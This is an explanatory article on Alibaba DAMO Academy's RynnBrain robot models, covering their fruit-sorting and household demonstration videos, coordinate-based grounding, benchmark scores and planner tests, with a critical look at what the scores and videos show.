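# RynnBrain's Robot Demonstrations: Fruit Sorting and Multi-Step Household Tasks

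## RynnBrain and its February 2026 robot videos

RynnBrain is a family of AI models for robots, made by DAMO Academy, the research and development institute of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. DAMO released the models as free downloads on 10 February 2026 and published videos of robots sorting fruit and doing household tasks.

Nearly all of the RynnBrain models take camera images and a plain-language request and produce text, which can include the position of an object in the image. Another model or a person has to turn that text into movement, such as closing a gripper on an orange, so a robot in a RynnBrain video depends on more than the RynnBrain model.

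### The release

Crystal Liu, writing for Alibaba's news site Alizila, listed three sizes of the basic model. Two are "dense" models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest has 30 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many smaller sub-networks and sends each piece of its input through only a few of them. It uses about 3 billion parameters at any moment, so its full label is 30B-A3B. The files are on Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, where developers share models and code.

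All three sizes of RynnBrain start from Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose Alibaba model that answers questions about images and video. DAMO trained it further on almost 20 million examples. *RynnBrain* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the technical report published a week after the launch, breaks these down by type. About 4.8 million are ordinary image and video material, included to preserve the model's general abilities. Some 7.7 million are questions about objects, rooms, quantities, written text and everyday activities, many of them about first-person video. Another 7.3 million teach the model to locate things such as an object, a free patch of table, a handle or a path for a hand to follow. The data also includes 160,000 examples of planning a manipulation task, less than one per cent of the total.

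DAMO then trained specialised versions. Liu's article and the project page by Dang and colleagues both list three, for planning, navigation and spatial reasoning. The technical report adds a fourth, RynnBrain-VLA, which moves a robot arm. In the table below, a sub-task is one short action in a longer task, such as picking up one orange.

| Model | Sizes in the technical report | What goes in | What comes out |
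|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain (basic model) | 2B, 8B, 30B-A3B | Images or video, and text | Text, boxes, points and paths |
| RynnBrain-Plan | 8B, 30B-A3B | Camera images, a goal, the steps so far | The next sub-task, with positions |
| RynnBrain-Nav | 2B, 8B, 30B-A3B | Camera images, a route in words | Move forward 30 cm, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop |
| RynnBrain-CoP | 8B | Video and a request | Reasoning in words and coordinates, then a position or path |
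| RynnBrain-VLA | 2B | A sub-task with positions, camera images, the arm's state | Movement commands |

Caixin Global (2026) counted seven open-source models in the release, as did 勃潺 (2026) in *达摩院开源具身大脑基模RynnBrain,首次让机器人拥有时空记忆*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. According to the Huanqiu report, the seven include both the basic models and the specialised ones. The basic model comes in three sizes, which leaves four specialised models, but the launch article names only three. One of those three probably came in two sizes, and RynnBrain-Plan is the most likely candidate.

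Huanqiu reported that RynnBrain set records on 16 public benchmarks for robot models and surpassed Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 and Nvidia's Cosmos Reason 2, while Liu called it "competitive with" both. Figures that DAMO published in July favour Liu's wording, at least for Google's model. *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter RynnBrain scored 70.9 on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about sizes, distances and layouts in indoor videos, compared with 45.8 for Gemini Robotics ER 1.5. Google's model led on ERQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about scenes a robot might face, with 54.8 to RynnBrain's 46.8. These tests all score answers to questions and involve no robot movement.

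RynnBrain entered a crowded field. Caixin Global's timeline for the five weeks before the launch includes a model from Galaxea AI that lets robots follow spoken-style commands without task-specific training, an open-source model from Spirit AI, and a $1.4 billion funding round for the American company Skild AI. DAMO had also released earlier robot models, including WorldVLA and RynnEC.

The February videos show the original RynnBrain models, and Alibaba has released more models since. Chen (2026), in *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models*, reported in June on a set of robot models under the Qwen name. The model card for Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain1.1-9B* dates RynnBrain's successor to 16 July. This version comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 122 billion parameters and builds on the newer Qwen3.5.

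### What the models are

RynnBrain is a vision-language model, which takes images or video and text as input and produces text. It follows a common design for such models. A vision encoder converts each picture into a series of numerical codes, or tokens. A connecting layer puts these into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token at each step.

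Training raises the probability of the right token. The quantity that DAMO's training procedure minimises is

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, V)

Here V is the image or video, y is the correct answer split into tokens, and the sum runs over those tokens. A correct token adds about 0.1 to the total if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1. The parameters shift more in the second case.

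DAMO made this scheme suitable for robots by adding positions to the tokens that the model can produce. Whatever a picture's resolution, its width and height each run from 0 to 1,000, and the model writes a location as whole numbers on that scale, the same way it writes words. Researchers call tying words to a position in an image "grounding". The position can be a box around an object, a set of points on a free surface, a path, or an affordance point, which is the spot on an object where a robot should act, such as the handle of a mug.

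Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples for one purpose. It can require few examples. For RynnBrain-Plan, Dang and colleagues collected 100 expert demonstrations for each of three table-top tasks. Navigation took far more, with 450,000 video clips from simulated buildings and another 300,000 samples, but a simulator can generate such clips without anyone operating a robot.

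No such shortcut was used for RynnBrain-VLA.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands for a robot, so each training example has to include the robot's movements. DAMO's staff recorded these by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The dataset covers six pick-and-place tasks with three objects, all performed on one type of robot arm from the German company Franka Emika. DAMO then fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter RynnBrain on these recordings for 60,000 steps of 32 examples each.

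The Huanqiu report describes two approaches to building robot software. Some developers start from movement and train VLAs, which often cope badly with new situations because movement data are scarce. Others start from vision-language models, which have learned a great deal about the world from pictures and text but tend to lack memory and give answers that do not fit the physical scene. RynnBrain takes the second approach, and DAMO presents it as a remedy for both weaknesses.

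The usual way to get the benefits of each is to have a planner select the next sub-task and a controller carry it out physically. In DAMO's system the planner is RynnBrain-Plan. At the launch, Zhao Deli, who heads DAMO's embodied intelligence laboratory, described a layered architecture of cerebrum and cerebellum. A planner can be large because it produces only one sentence per sub-task. A controller has to supply commands for as long as the arm is moving, and Dang and colleagues chose the smallest RynnBrain for that job because it responds faster.

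In one series of DAMO's tests, a person acted as the controller, carrying out sub-tasks from RynnBrain-Plan with a handheld gripper called a Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). Dang and colleagues used a person so that they could measure the planning by itself, without fumbled grasps affecting the result. They tested RynnBrain-VLA separately, then combined the planner and VLA in a system that ran on a Franka robot without a person in the loop.

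### One instruction, from camera to gripper

One of DAMO's test instructions is for the system to sort the fruits on a table and put each type in a row. Before the system moves anything, the table might hold some oranges and apples.

RynnBrain-Plan receives a camera image, the goal and a short set of rules for the answer. The answer should be a single complete sentence, with positions inside marked tags: two corner points for an object, one "affordance point" for where to grip, and one point for where to put something down. In an invented example, the output might be "pick up the orange", with a box from (350, 560) to (450, 740) and an affordance point at (400, 650). In an image 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, that affordance point would be 512 pixels from the left edge and 468 from the top.

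The positions matter because words alone can be ambiguous. If there are three oranges on the table, a box around one of them tells the controller which one "pick up the orange" refers to.

RynnBrain-VLA receives the sub-task as text with coordinates, the picture from the start of the task, current images from three cameras, and a reading of the arm's state. The starting picture is included because coordinates only make sense relative to a particular image, and the live views change as soon as the arm starts to move.

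This model outputs a chunk, which is a short sequence of movement commands. It uses a method called flow matching, which starts with random numbers in place of the commands. The network computes which way to shift the numbers, shifts them a little, and repeats until they form a usable movement. It learned to do this from the teleoperated recordings, by practicing turning random numbers back into the movements a person had made. DAMO needed few changes to adapt a vision-language model for this. Three small added layers translate the random numbers, the stage of the process and the finished commands into and out of the format that the rest of the network uses.

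The arm carries out the commands, new camera images come in, and RynnBrain-VLA produces another chunk of commands. Once the gripper has the orange, the planner's next sentence can give the controller a place to put it, again as a point in the image. RynnBrain-Plan handles the task as a conversation in which each new image is a turn and earlier turns stay available as a record of what has happened. When a person is the controller, the sequence is the same up to the planner's sentence, after which the person's own sight and hand movements replace the chunks of commands.

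### The videos

The fruit video is the best documented, though only second-hand. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Debuts AI That Helps Robots Understand Their Surroundings* cites a 10 February report by the American broadcaster CNBC on a video from DAMO Academy, in which a robot identifies fruit and places it in a basket. According to PYMNTS, CNBC said that such a task looks simple but depends on complex AI. eWeek's *Alibaba Launches RynnBrain AI Model for Robots*, which also draws on CNBC, describes the same actions and says they require object recognition, spatial awareness and coordinated movement. Neither article names the robot or gives the instruction it received.

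Another clip shows a robot sorting food by category. The technical report describes a test that sounds similar, called Object Classification, in which RynnBrain-Plan has to group the food on a table and arrange it in rows. In harder versions, the rows must go on either side of a mug, and fruit already in a bowl must stay there. It is unclear whether the clip comes from this test, because the fruit in the press accounts ends up in a basket, and none of the test's three instructions mentions a basket.

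Another clip shows a robot returning a plate to its original place. Two of DAMO's planning tests include plates, one about laying out tableware for three or four people and one about clearing a table. Neither involves returning a plate to its previous position, so their instructions cannot be used in place of the clip's missing instruction.

The conditions of the remaining two clips, in which a robot picks oranges and moves milk from a fridge, are undocumented.

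The only text in the "Real-Robot Demos" section of DAMO's project page is an instruction to click on a video to enlarge it. The videos have no captions linking them to a test, robot or model. Liu's launch article does not mention the videos.

The technical report reproduces its footage as series of still images and explains it in more detail. Two series show RynnBrain-Plan working through a multi-step task, which the captions say a human expert carried out with a UMI. The caption for another multi-step task names RynnBrain-VLA. In a further series, the model only proposes the next step for a scene from AgiBot's collection of robot recordings, with no live robot involved. DAMO therefore had at least three kinds of planning footage in February 2026, and readers can tell them apart in the report but not on the project page, which has no text identifying them.

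### What the descriptions leave out

DAMO does record such details when it reports measurements. For the February tests of RynnBrain-VLA, Dang and colleagues report running ten trials per task, changing the arrangement of the objects and the target each time. When they tested the planner, they repeated every task five times, and trained people judged how much of it the system had completed. In the more detailed July report, Li and colleagues name the three robots they used, describe 20 trials per task from randomised starting positions, and specify the computer, a workstation with a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card.

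For the February clips, the published descriptions give none of the following:

- The make of the robot, the number of its arms, and the type of gripper or hand. The technical report offers hints that point in different directions: RynnBrain-VLA learned from a single model of Franka arm, while the standard prompt for the planner tells it that it is a robot with two arms.
- The exact instruction, and whether the robot received it once at the start or got a new one for every step.
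- Which RynnBrain model was running, and in which size.
- What served as the controller. It could have been RynnBrain-VLA, some other VLA, or a person, either with a hand-held gripper or by teleoperation.
- The playback speed, and whether anyone cut the footage. Developers often speed up videos of robots, since the movements can be slow to watch.
- How many attempts came before the one in the video, and how they ended.
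- Whether someone stepped in along the way, for instance to straighten a piece of fruit or restart a stalled arm.
- How closely the scene matched the examples used for fine-tuning. A robot might be handling the same fruit on the same table as in its training recordings, or objects that appear in none of them.

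## How the robot finds the right fruit and the right place

To move an orange into a basket, a robot's software has to use the camera image to tell the orange from an apple, locate it in the picture, choose a spot on it to touch, and choose a free place to put it down. A system can do one of these well and fail at another, so DAMO scores them separately.

### Hard cases on the table and in the fridge

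Common fruit is easy to name, but an object is harder to identify when a request describes it only by its use. The sample prompt on Alibaba DAMO Academy's model card for RynnBrain 1.1 is a request for a box around an appliance that can heat food quickly, without the word "microwave". DAMO's closest test of naming is RynnBrain-Object, a set of questions about an object's category, colour, material and other attributes, with some counting. The 8-billion-parameter RynnBrain scored 71.2 on it, compared with 41.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model DAMO started from.

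A name alone cannot single out one of several identical oranges. Dang and colleagues tried a system in which Google's Gemini wrote plans in words alone and π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, carried them out. That system often mismatched objects and places when several objects were identical. DAMO's own controller, which receives coordinates, touched the right object first in 97 per cent of its arm trials. This is only a rough comparison, because Dang and colleagues give no error count for the Gemini system and the two systems used different planners and controllers.

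Fruit in a bowl is harder still. Under one of DAMO's sorting instructions, the robot must leave such fruit alone. An orange in the bowl looks just like one on the table, so the software has to work out which oranges are in the bowl and exclude them. If it drew a box around one of those, it would have correctly found an orange but failed to follow the instruction.

The fruit may also be missing. DAMO's standard prompt for locating things requires coordinates for one object, which leaves no obvious way to answer that there is no banana. *ACE-Brain-0.6* (2026), which presents a competing model, describes a test with 2,591 questions about images from robot recordings, including some questions where the target is absent.

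When a jar partly hides a milk carton, both the box and the touching point are harder to place. Suppose the jar covers the left 60 per cent of the carton. The touching point has to be on the visible strip, because a gripper heading for the middle of the carton would hit the glass. It is also unclear whether the box should surround the whole carton or only the visible strip, and those two boxes overlap by only 40 per cent. DAMO publishes no separate score for partly hidden objects. To teach RynnBrain 1.1 where a gripper should make contact, Li and colleagues rendered images and discarded views in which something largely hid the object. That makes sense because a model cannot learn a contact point from a picture that does not show it, but it leaves fewer training examples that resemble a crowded fridge.

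RynnBrain marks free space with points, but a point doesn't indicate whether an object will fit there. For example, an orange 8 cm across won't fit at a point 2 cm from a mug, even though the table is empty at that point.

### Boxes, points and paths as whole numbers

RynnBrain gives all of these positions on a scale of 0 to 1,000. It can mark free space with a series of points, and it marks a path with up to ten points in order. For video input, the answer also includes the number of the frame the coordinates belong to.

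Dang and colleagues show an example with the request to lift the patterned pillow on the far left of a sofa. RynnBrain-CoP, the version that mixes reasoning in words with coordinates, puts a box around the pillow from (213, 185) to (480, 489) in frame 7. It then gives (347, 369) as the affordance point. In an image 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, that point is at

x = 347 / 1000 × 1280 ≈ 444 pixels from the left

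y = 369 / 1000 × 720 ≈ 266 pixels from the top

This point is halfway across the box and a little below its middle, a sensible place to grab a pillow. One step on the scale is 1.28 pixels across or 0.72 pixels down, so rounding to whole numbers moves a point by less than a pixel, and any serious error has to come from how the model interprets the picture.

The output format doesn't ensure that the coordinates within an answer are consistent. In another example DAMO chose to illustrate the model's reasoning, the request is to move black chopsticks from a container to a metal rack. The model's box around the chopsticks runs from 81 to 206 across the picture, but its path for moving them starts at 258 in the same frame, which is about 67 pixels to the right of the box in a 1,280-pixel-wide image. Either the box or the start of the path must be wrong.

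### Why a flat point needs depth

An arm needs a position in three dimensions, and a pixel supplies only a direction from the camera. The pinhole camera model, which treats a camera as a single point through which all light passes, makes this precise. An object that is X metres to the right of the camera's line of sight, Y metres below it and Z metres in front of the camera appears at pixel (u, v), where

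u = f·X/Z + cₓ

v = f·Y/Z + cᵧ

Here f is the focal length in pixels and (cₓ, cᵧ) is the centre of the image. Solving for the position gives

X = (u − cₓ)·Z/f

Y = (v − cᵧ)·Z/f

The object's horizontal and vertical positions both depend on its depth, Z, which can't be determined from the pixel coordinates alone. For example, a camera might have a focal length of 900 pixels and an image centre at (640, 360). If an object at pixel (444, 266) is half a metre in front of this camera, it is 10.9 cm to the left of the camera's line of sight and 5.2 cm above it. At one metre, it is 21.8 cm to the left and 10.4 cm above. These two positions are more than half a metre apart but appear at the same pixel.

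A robot can get the missing distance from a depth camera, from a second view at a different angle, or from the known height of a table. The point has to be right first. In the case of the half-hidden milk, a depth reading taken at a pixel on the jar gives the distance to the jar rather than the milk. DAMO's RynnBrain-VLA takes images from three cameras and has to learn from its training recordings how far to reach. Li and colleagues say that a contact point from RynnBrain 1.1 is not a complete grasp, and they leave the depth, the direction of approach and the opening of the gripper to the controller.

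RynnBrain 1.1 partly fills the gap. Its 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions can predict a three-dimensional box from one image and the camera's focal length and centre. Nine numbers describe the box: three for the position of its centre and three for its size, in metres, and three for its orientation, in radians. On SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor scenes, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 41.1, compared with 48.3 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER.

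The scoring there is loose for objects as small as fruit. A predicted box passes if the volume it shares with the true box is at least 15 per cent of the volume the two cover together. A box for an 8 cm orange could be nearly 6 cm too far away and still pass. That may be accurate enough for walking up to a chair, but a gripper would miss the orange.

### What RynnBrain-Bench measures

Most of DAMO's evidence about pointing comes from its own test, RynnBrain-Bench, which has 12,000 questions about 3,616 video clips averaging 160 frames each. DAMO filmed the clips indoors from a first-person viewpoint, and human annotators checked the questions and answers over several rounds. The questions cover object properties, spatial relations, grounding (drawing a box) and pointing. The pointing questions cover free areas, affordance points and paths (trajectories).

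For grounding and pointing, the model must first pick a frame in which the target is visible. If it picks a wrong frame, it scores zero, however accurate its coordinates are.

| Task | What earns the score | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Overlap with the true box above 0.5 | 62.8 | 81.6 |
| Free areas | Share of points inside the correct region | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Affordance | Closeness to a correct touching point | 82.9 | 90.4 |
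| Trajectory | Closeness to a reference path | 63.4 | 64.5 |

The overlap in the grounding test is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A box of the right size passes if it is off to one side by less than a third of its width, or up to 2.7 cm for an 8 cm orange. A gripper aimed at the centre of such a box would still reach the fruit, but well off its middle. The grounding score of 81.6 therefore indicates fairly well whether RynnBrain finds the right object, but less well where a gripper should go.

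The gain on free areas is the largest of the four, which may be because nearly half of the 7.3 million examples DAMO used to teach RynnBrain to locate things are about areas. *LightNav-0* (2026) reports a similar result for a different navigation system. After comparable training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL improved most on Where2Place, a test of finding free space, gaining 12.6 points. Its next largest gain, 11.9 points, was on RefSpatial-Bench, a test of pointing to things described by their relations to other things. General models seem to start out poor at this kind of task and learn it quickly.

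Even so, 56.2 is a low score for a robot that has to put fruit in a row. RynnBrain-Plan outputs only one point for each placement, so no other points can compensate for a bad one. Table-top scenes should be easier than RynnBrain-Bench, because the current camera image is usually the right frame. *Anvil* (2026) lists a score of 67.0 for the same RynnBrain model on Where2Place, which uses still images. That is better, but it could still mean many misplaced oranges.

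Trajectory scores barely improved. DAMO places 15 evenly spaced points on each path and computes the discrete Fréchet distance, which is roughly the length of leash needed if a person walked one path and a dog the other, with neither turning back. The score falls exponentially as this distance grows. The 2-billion-parameter RynnBrain scored 66.6, ahead of the 8-billion-parameter version, and RynnBrain-CoP reached 71.2 by reasoning before it answered. Reasoning added less on free areas, where RynnBrain-CoP scored 59.6, and nothing on affordance. The trajectory score matters least of the four for sorting fruit, because DAMO's planner passes boxes and points to the controller, which generates its own movement.

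RynnBrain also has an advantage on this test because DAMO made the questions with much the same process it used for part of RynnBrain's training data, and the answers must follow a format that RynnBrain practised. RoboBrain 2.0, a rival with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.0 on DAMO's grounding questions but 54.0 on RefSpatial-Bench. It must be able to locate some objects to score 54, so the zero probably reflects the choice of frame or the answer format. The same factors may partly affect the comparison with Qwen3-VL-8B.

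### The affordance score of 90.4

An affordance score of 90.4 sounds close to perfect. The formula for a single answer in the right frame is

score = exp(−d)

where d is the average distance from each predicted point to the nearest correct one. The meaning of the score depends on the unit of d, which Dang and colleagues do not state alongside the formula. For the related rewards that they used in training RynnBrain-CoP, they first converted all coordinates to fractions between 0 and 1. The benchmark almost certainly does the same. If d were in steps of the 0-to-1,000 scale, a miss by one step would cut the score to 0.37, and an average of 90.4 would require nearly every answer to match the annotation exactly.

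When d is measured as a fraction of the image, an error of 0.1 scores 0.90. In the camera example above, the image covers a strip 1.42 m wide at a distance of one metre, so a sideways error of 0.1 is 14 cm. The robot would reach past the orange, possibly to the next one, despite the high score. The lowest possible score in the right frame is about 0.24, when the chosen point and the correct point are in opposite corners. If the correct points were spread evenly across the image, a program that always chose the middle of the right frame would average about 0.69.

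The average score also combines wrong frames with inaccurate points, so it doesn't show how often each occurs. RynnBrain could average 90.4 by always finding the right frame and missing by 0.1, by choosing the wrong frame one time in 20 and typically missing by 0.05, or by choosing the wrong frame about one time in ten and otherwise pointing perfectly. For a robot looking at a table, the last of these would be excellent, but the first would be unusable.

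For the same reason, the gap between the two models may be larger than it looks. If frames did not affect the scores, Qwen3-VL-8B's 82.9 would correspond to a typical error of 0.19, nearly twice RynnBrain's 0.10.

RynnBrain scores much lower on other pointing tests. On ShareRobot-Affordance, which DAMO did not create, RynnBrain-8B scored 44.7 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.0. *Anvil* lists only 11.7 for RynnBrain-8B on VABench-Point, another pointing test, although an unfamiliar answer format could explain part of that low score. RynnBrain beats its base model on both ShareRobot-Affordance and DAMO's own test, so the improvement looks real. But the score of 90.4 does not mean that the robot has a 90 per cent chance of touching an orange in the right place.

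Li and colleagues had a related problem evaluating the contact points in RynnBrain 1.1. A mug or an orange has many good places to grip, and measuring the distance to one annotated point penalises the others. They therefore published pictures instead of a score. The pictures show the model selecting a mug's handle and changing its answer when the mug is upside down.

### RynnBrain 1.1 and its rivals

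The July 2026 models improved most on tests that involve relations between objects.

| Test | RynnBrain-8B | RynnBrain 1.1-9B | RynnBrain 1.1-122B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 81.6 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 62.1 |
| Free areas | 56.2 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Affordance | 90.4 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 86.0 |
| Trajectory | 64.5 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 72.0 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 67.2 | 79.1 | 65.5 |
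| RoboSpatial-Pointing | 60.1 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 27.0 |

The first four rows are from RynnBrain-Bench. RynnBrain's weakest result among these is still on free areas. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, scores slightly higher there and on trajectories, even though DAMO built the benchmark. RefSpatial-Bench is closer to the problem of the fruit in the bowl, and the largest RynnBrain scores 20 points higher on it than the February model. However, DAMO trained on RefSpatial, the dataset that accompanies this benchmark, so the questions were not entirely new to the model.

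RoboSpatial-Pointing includes requests such as marking the empty space to the left of a vacuum cleaner, which is similar to finding a spot beside a mug. With the upgrade, the 9-billion-parameter model gained almost ten points on this test, but its score on the same benchmark's yes-or-no questions fell from 80.0 to 68.0. The 2-billion-parameter model got worse at both kinds of question.

Rival models have also improved. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) reports 67.0 on RefSpatial-Bench for a 27-billion-parameter model, level with the much smaller RynnBrain 1.1-9B. It lists 57.5 for the 30-billion-parameter RynnBrain, slightly below DAMO's own figure of 59.2. *RynnUnify* (2026) reports 60.3 for a model that combines planning with video prediction. The largest RynnBrain 1.1 scores 79.1, well above all of these.

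DAMO's comparison with Google is already out of date. Li and colleagues list a RefSpatial-Bench score of 48.5 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but Google DeepMind (2026) had released version 1.6 in April and reported that it beat 1.5 on all four tasks in its chart. At the end of July, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claimed the highest accuracy across all the core abilities Google tested. The newest general-purpose models in DAMO's July tables are GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, while *ACE-Brain-0.6* uses GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon for comparison.

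## How "sort the fruit" becomes a series of steps

After locating every orange and apple on a table, the robot still has to decide which one to move first and where that fruit's row should go. Planning means choosing the next sub-task based on the goal and what has happened so far.

Planning errors look different from errors in perception or movement. If the software mistakes an apple for an orange, perception has failed. If it correctly identifies an orange but removes it from a finished row, the plan was wrong. If the orange slips from the gripper, the plan may have been good.

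Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, wrote the division between planner and controller as two probabilities. Their system, from Physical Intelligence, has a vision-language model as its planner and the company's π0 VLA as its controller. In slightly simplified notation:

planner: p(c | I, r)

controller: p(A | I, c, q)

Here r is the person's request, I is the current set of camera images, c is a short command, q is the position of the robot's joints and gripper, and A is a chunk of movement commands. The controller's line does not include r, so the controller receives "pick up the orange" but not "sort the fruit" and cannot detect that an orange is going into the wrong row.

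Dang and colleagues based the size of RynnBrain's sub-tasks on Hi Robot, where a sub-task is typically a single action, such as picking up one item, and lasts one to three seconds. To prepare training data, a DAMO model divided long robot tasks into sub-tasks of this size, and human annotators checked the result. DAMO then added boxes and points to randomly selected camera frames.

### What RynnBrain-Plan writes

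RynnBrain-Plan answers with one sentence per sub-task. These two follow the pattern of DAMO's published examples, with invented coordinates:

Pick up the *affordance* (225, 600) of the *object* (180, 520), (270, 680) with the left arm.

Place the *object* (180, 380), (270, 540) on the *area* (300, 200).

The italic words stand for tags around the coordinates, and the examples omit the frame numbers. Moving one orange takes two answers, one for picking it up and one for placing it. The box in the placing sentence is higher in the picture because the orange is now hanging from the gripper.

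Neither sentence contains the word "orange". DAMO's examples replace the noun with coordinates, so if the box is around an apple by mistake, the controller has no word to check it against.

The prompt's rules require coordinates in every answer. They provide no form for asking a question or for reporting that the task is finished.

### Four pieces of fruit, eight sub-tasks

Suppose two oranges and two apples are scattered across a table, and the instruction is to put each type in a row. A good series of answers might contain the following:

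| Sub-task | Box around the fruit | Where to grip or put down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up an orange | (180, 520), (270, 680) | Grip at (225, 600) |
| 2. Place it | (180, 380), (270, 540) | Put down at (300, 200) |
| 3. Pick up the other orange | (520, 500), (610, 660) | Grip at (565, 580) |
| 4. Place it | (520, 360), (610, 520) | Put down at (420, 200) |
| 5. Pick up an apple | (350, 600), (440, 760) | Grip at (395, 680) |
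| 6. Place it | (350, 460), (440, 620) | Put down at (300, 400) |
| 7. Pick up the other apple | (690, 620), (780, 780) | Grip at (735, 700) |
| 8. Place it | (690, 480), (780, 640) | Put down at (420, 400) |

Many other plans would work. The four pieces of fruit can go in 24 orders, and the rows could run along any free part of the table. None of the eight answers states the layout. The row of oranges first appears in sub-task 4, when the planner has to choose a point level with the orange already in place and far enough away from it. The fruit is 90 units wide on the 0-to-1,000 scale, and the two points are 120 units apart. A point 40 units further left would make the oranges collide.

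If the instruction also says to put the rows on either side of a mug, there are still eight sub-tasks, but the points for placing the oranges must be on one side of the mug and those for the apples on the other. Fruit that has to stay in a bowl adds no sub-tasks, but it does add more fruit that the robot could pick up by mistake.

### The tests with a person as controller

DAMO's Object Classification test is the closest measured counterpart to the fruit video. The easy instruction is to put each type of fruit in a row. The medium one adds that the rows must go on either side of the mug, and the hard one also forbids moving the fruit in the bowl.

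A person using the UMI gripper acted as the controller, so the scores measure planning alone. Small pointing errors hardly affect them, because a person told to grip 3 cm from an orange's center will still pick up the orange.

Dang and colleagues tested four tasks this way. RynnBrain-Plan learned three of them from 100 demonstrations each, but had no demonstrations of the fourth, table bussing (clearing a table). Annotators judged task progress, and each score below is the average over five attempts.

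| Task | Demonstrations | 8B: easy, medium, hard | 30B: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Classification | 100 | 100, 100, 75 | 85, 91, 62 |
| Desk Organization | 100 | 100, 41, 55 | 84, 92, 75 |
| Distribute Tableware | 100 | 92, 61, 78 | 95, 62, 75 |
| Table Bussing | None | 100, 71, 30 | 100, 90, 100 |

When a person did the moving, the 8B model sorted the fruit perfectly until the bowl was introduced. These are good results for 100 demonstrations, though the model was trained on this task.

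The difficulty labels are a poor guide to the scores. Scores rose in six of the 16 cases where a task moved up a level, from easy to medium or from medium to hard. The report's appendix gives identical instructions for medium and hard desk organisation. That may be a copying error, or the two levels may differ only in what was on the desk, since DAMO says the scenes also became more complex. The 8B model scored 14 points higher on hard than on medium, and the 30B model scored 17 points lower.

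### What a score of 75 means

Task progress is the percentage of a task's sub-tasks that are complete at the end of an attempt. For five attempts at a task with K sub-tasks, the average is

task progress = 100 × (sub-tasks complete in all five attempts) / (5 × K)

DAMO does not give K for the fruit tests. Twelve sub-tasks, enough to pick up and place six pieces of fruit, would fit both models' scores on the hard version, because 45 out of 60 is 75 per cent and 37 out of 60 rounds to 62 per cent. Eleven or 13 sub-tasks would also fit.

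With 12 sub-tasks, a score of 75 means that the planner left an average of three undone per attempt. The score doesn't show how often it finished sorting the fruit. The planner could have left exactly three sub-tasks undone every time and never finished, or it could have finished three out of five attempts, stopped halfway through another, and completed only a quarter of the last.

A success rate would distinguish these cases, and DAMO's July report gives one for its arm tests, along with a process score similar to task progress. One of these tests, sprinkling petals, has four sub-tasks, so 20 attempts include 80 sub-tasks. Li and colleagues report that RynnBrain-VLA completed 70 of them and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, completed 69. But RynnBrain-VLA finished the whole task 17 times and GR00T 15. There is no success rate for the February planning tests.

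The instruction about the bowl causes another problem, because a count of completed sub-tasks has no obvious way to include an action that should not have happened. A planner could complete 12 of 12 sub-tasks by having all the loose fruit put in rows, then disobey the instruction by having an orange taken out of the bowl. Dang and colleagues do not explain how the annotators scored such a case.

DAMO cites Hi Robot as the source of its measure, but Shi and colleagues counted the objects that ended up in the right place, which would catch the orange from the bowl. They ran 20 trials per task and method, and their evaluator did not know which method was running. DAMO mentions no such precaution, which would have been useful because a judge has to decide whether a crooked line of apples counts as a row.

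### Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL

DAMO ran the same tests with Gemini 3 Pro and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as planners. On the hard desk task, both scored near zero, while the larger RynnBrain-Plan scored 75. On the hard version of table bussing, Gemini scored about 60, Qwen3-VL less than 10, and the larger RynnBrain-Plan 100. The larger RynnBrain-Plan outscored both in every test except the medium tableware task, which required placing cups to the diners' right.

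DAMO probably did not fine-tune Qwen3-VL or Gemini for planning. Dang and colleagues say they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL for comparison in their navigation and arm tests, but they don't say this about planning. Google does not release Gemini's parameters, so DAMO could not have trained it the same way as its own model. The comparison on fruit, desks and tableware is therefore most likely between one planner fine-tuned for the task and two that were not.

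One planner's large lead over another can come from practice on familiar material. *Robix* (2025) presents a planner from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on familiar and unfamiliar material by the percentage of next steps each gets right.

| Test set | Robix 32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions by the user, familiar type | 92.5 | 55.9 | 36.6 |
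| Long multi-stage tasks, familiar type | 96.6 | 79.3 | 17.3 |
| Everyday tasks from AgiBot recordings, unfamiliar | 64.4 | 52.6 | 11.8 |
| Scripts with new tasks and objects | 86.8 | 83.8 | 3.0 |

ByteDance's planner still led on unfamiliar material, but by much less.

DAMO's own results also show that RynnBrain's general training was not enough by itself. A RynnBrain-Plan that DAMO trained without dialogue history scored zero on every hard task, no better than the untrained rivals on the hard desk task. The most informative comparison would be with a Qwen3-VL trained on the same 300 demonstrations. DAMO did make that kind of comparison for navigation, where the 2-billion-parameter RynnBrain's success rate was 7.2 percentage points higher than that of the equivalent Qwen3-VL. That advantage is much smaller than the gaps in the planning tests.

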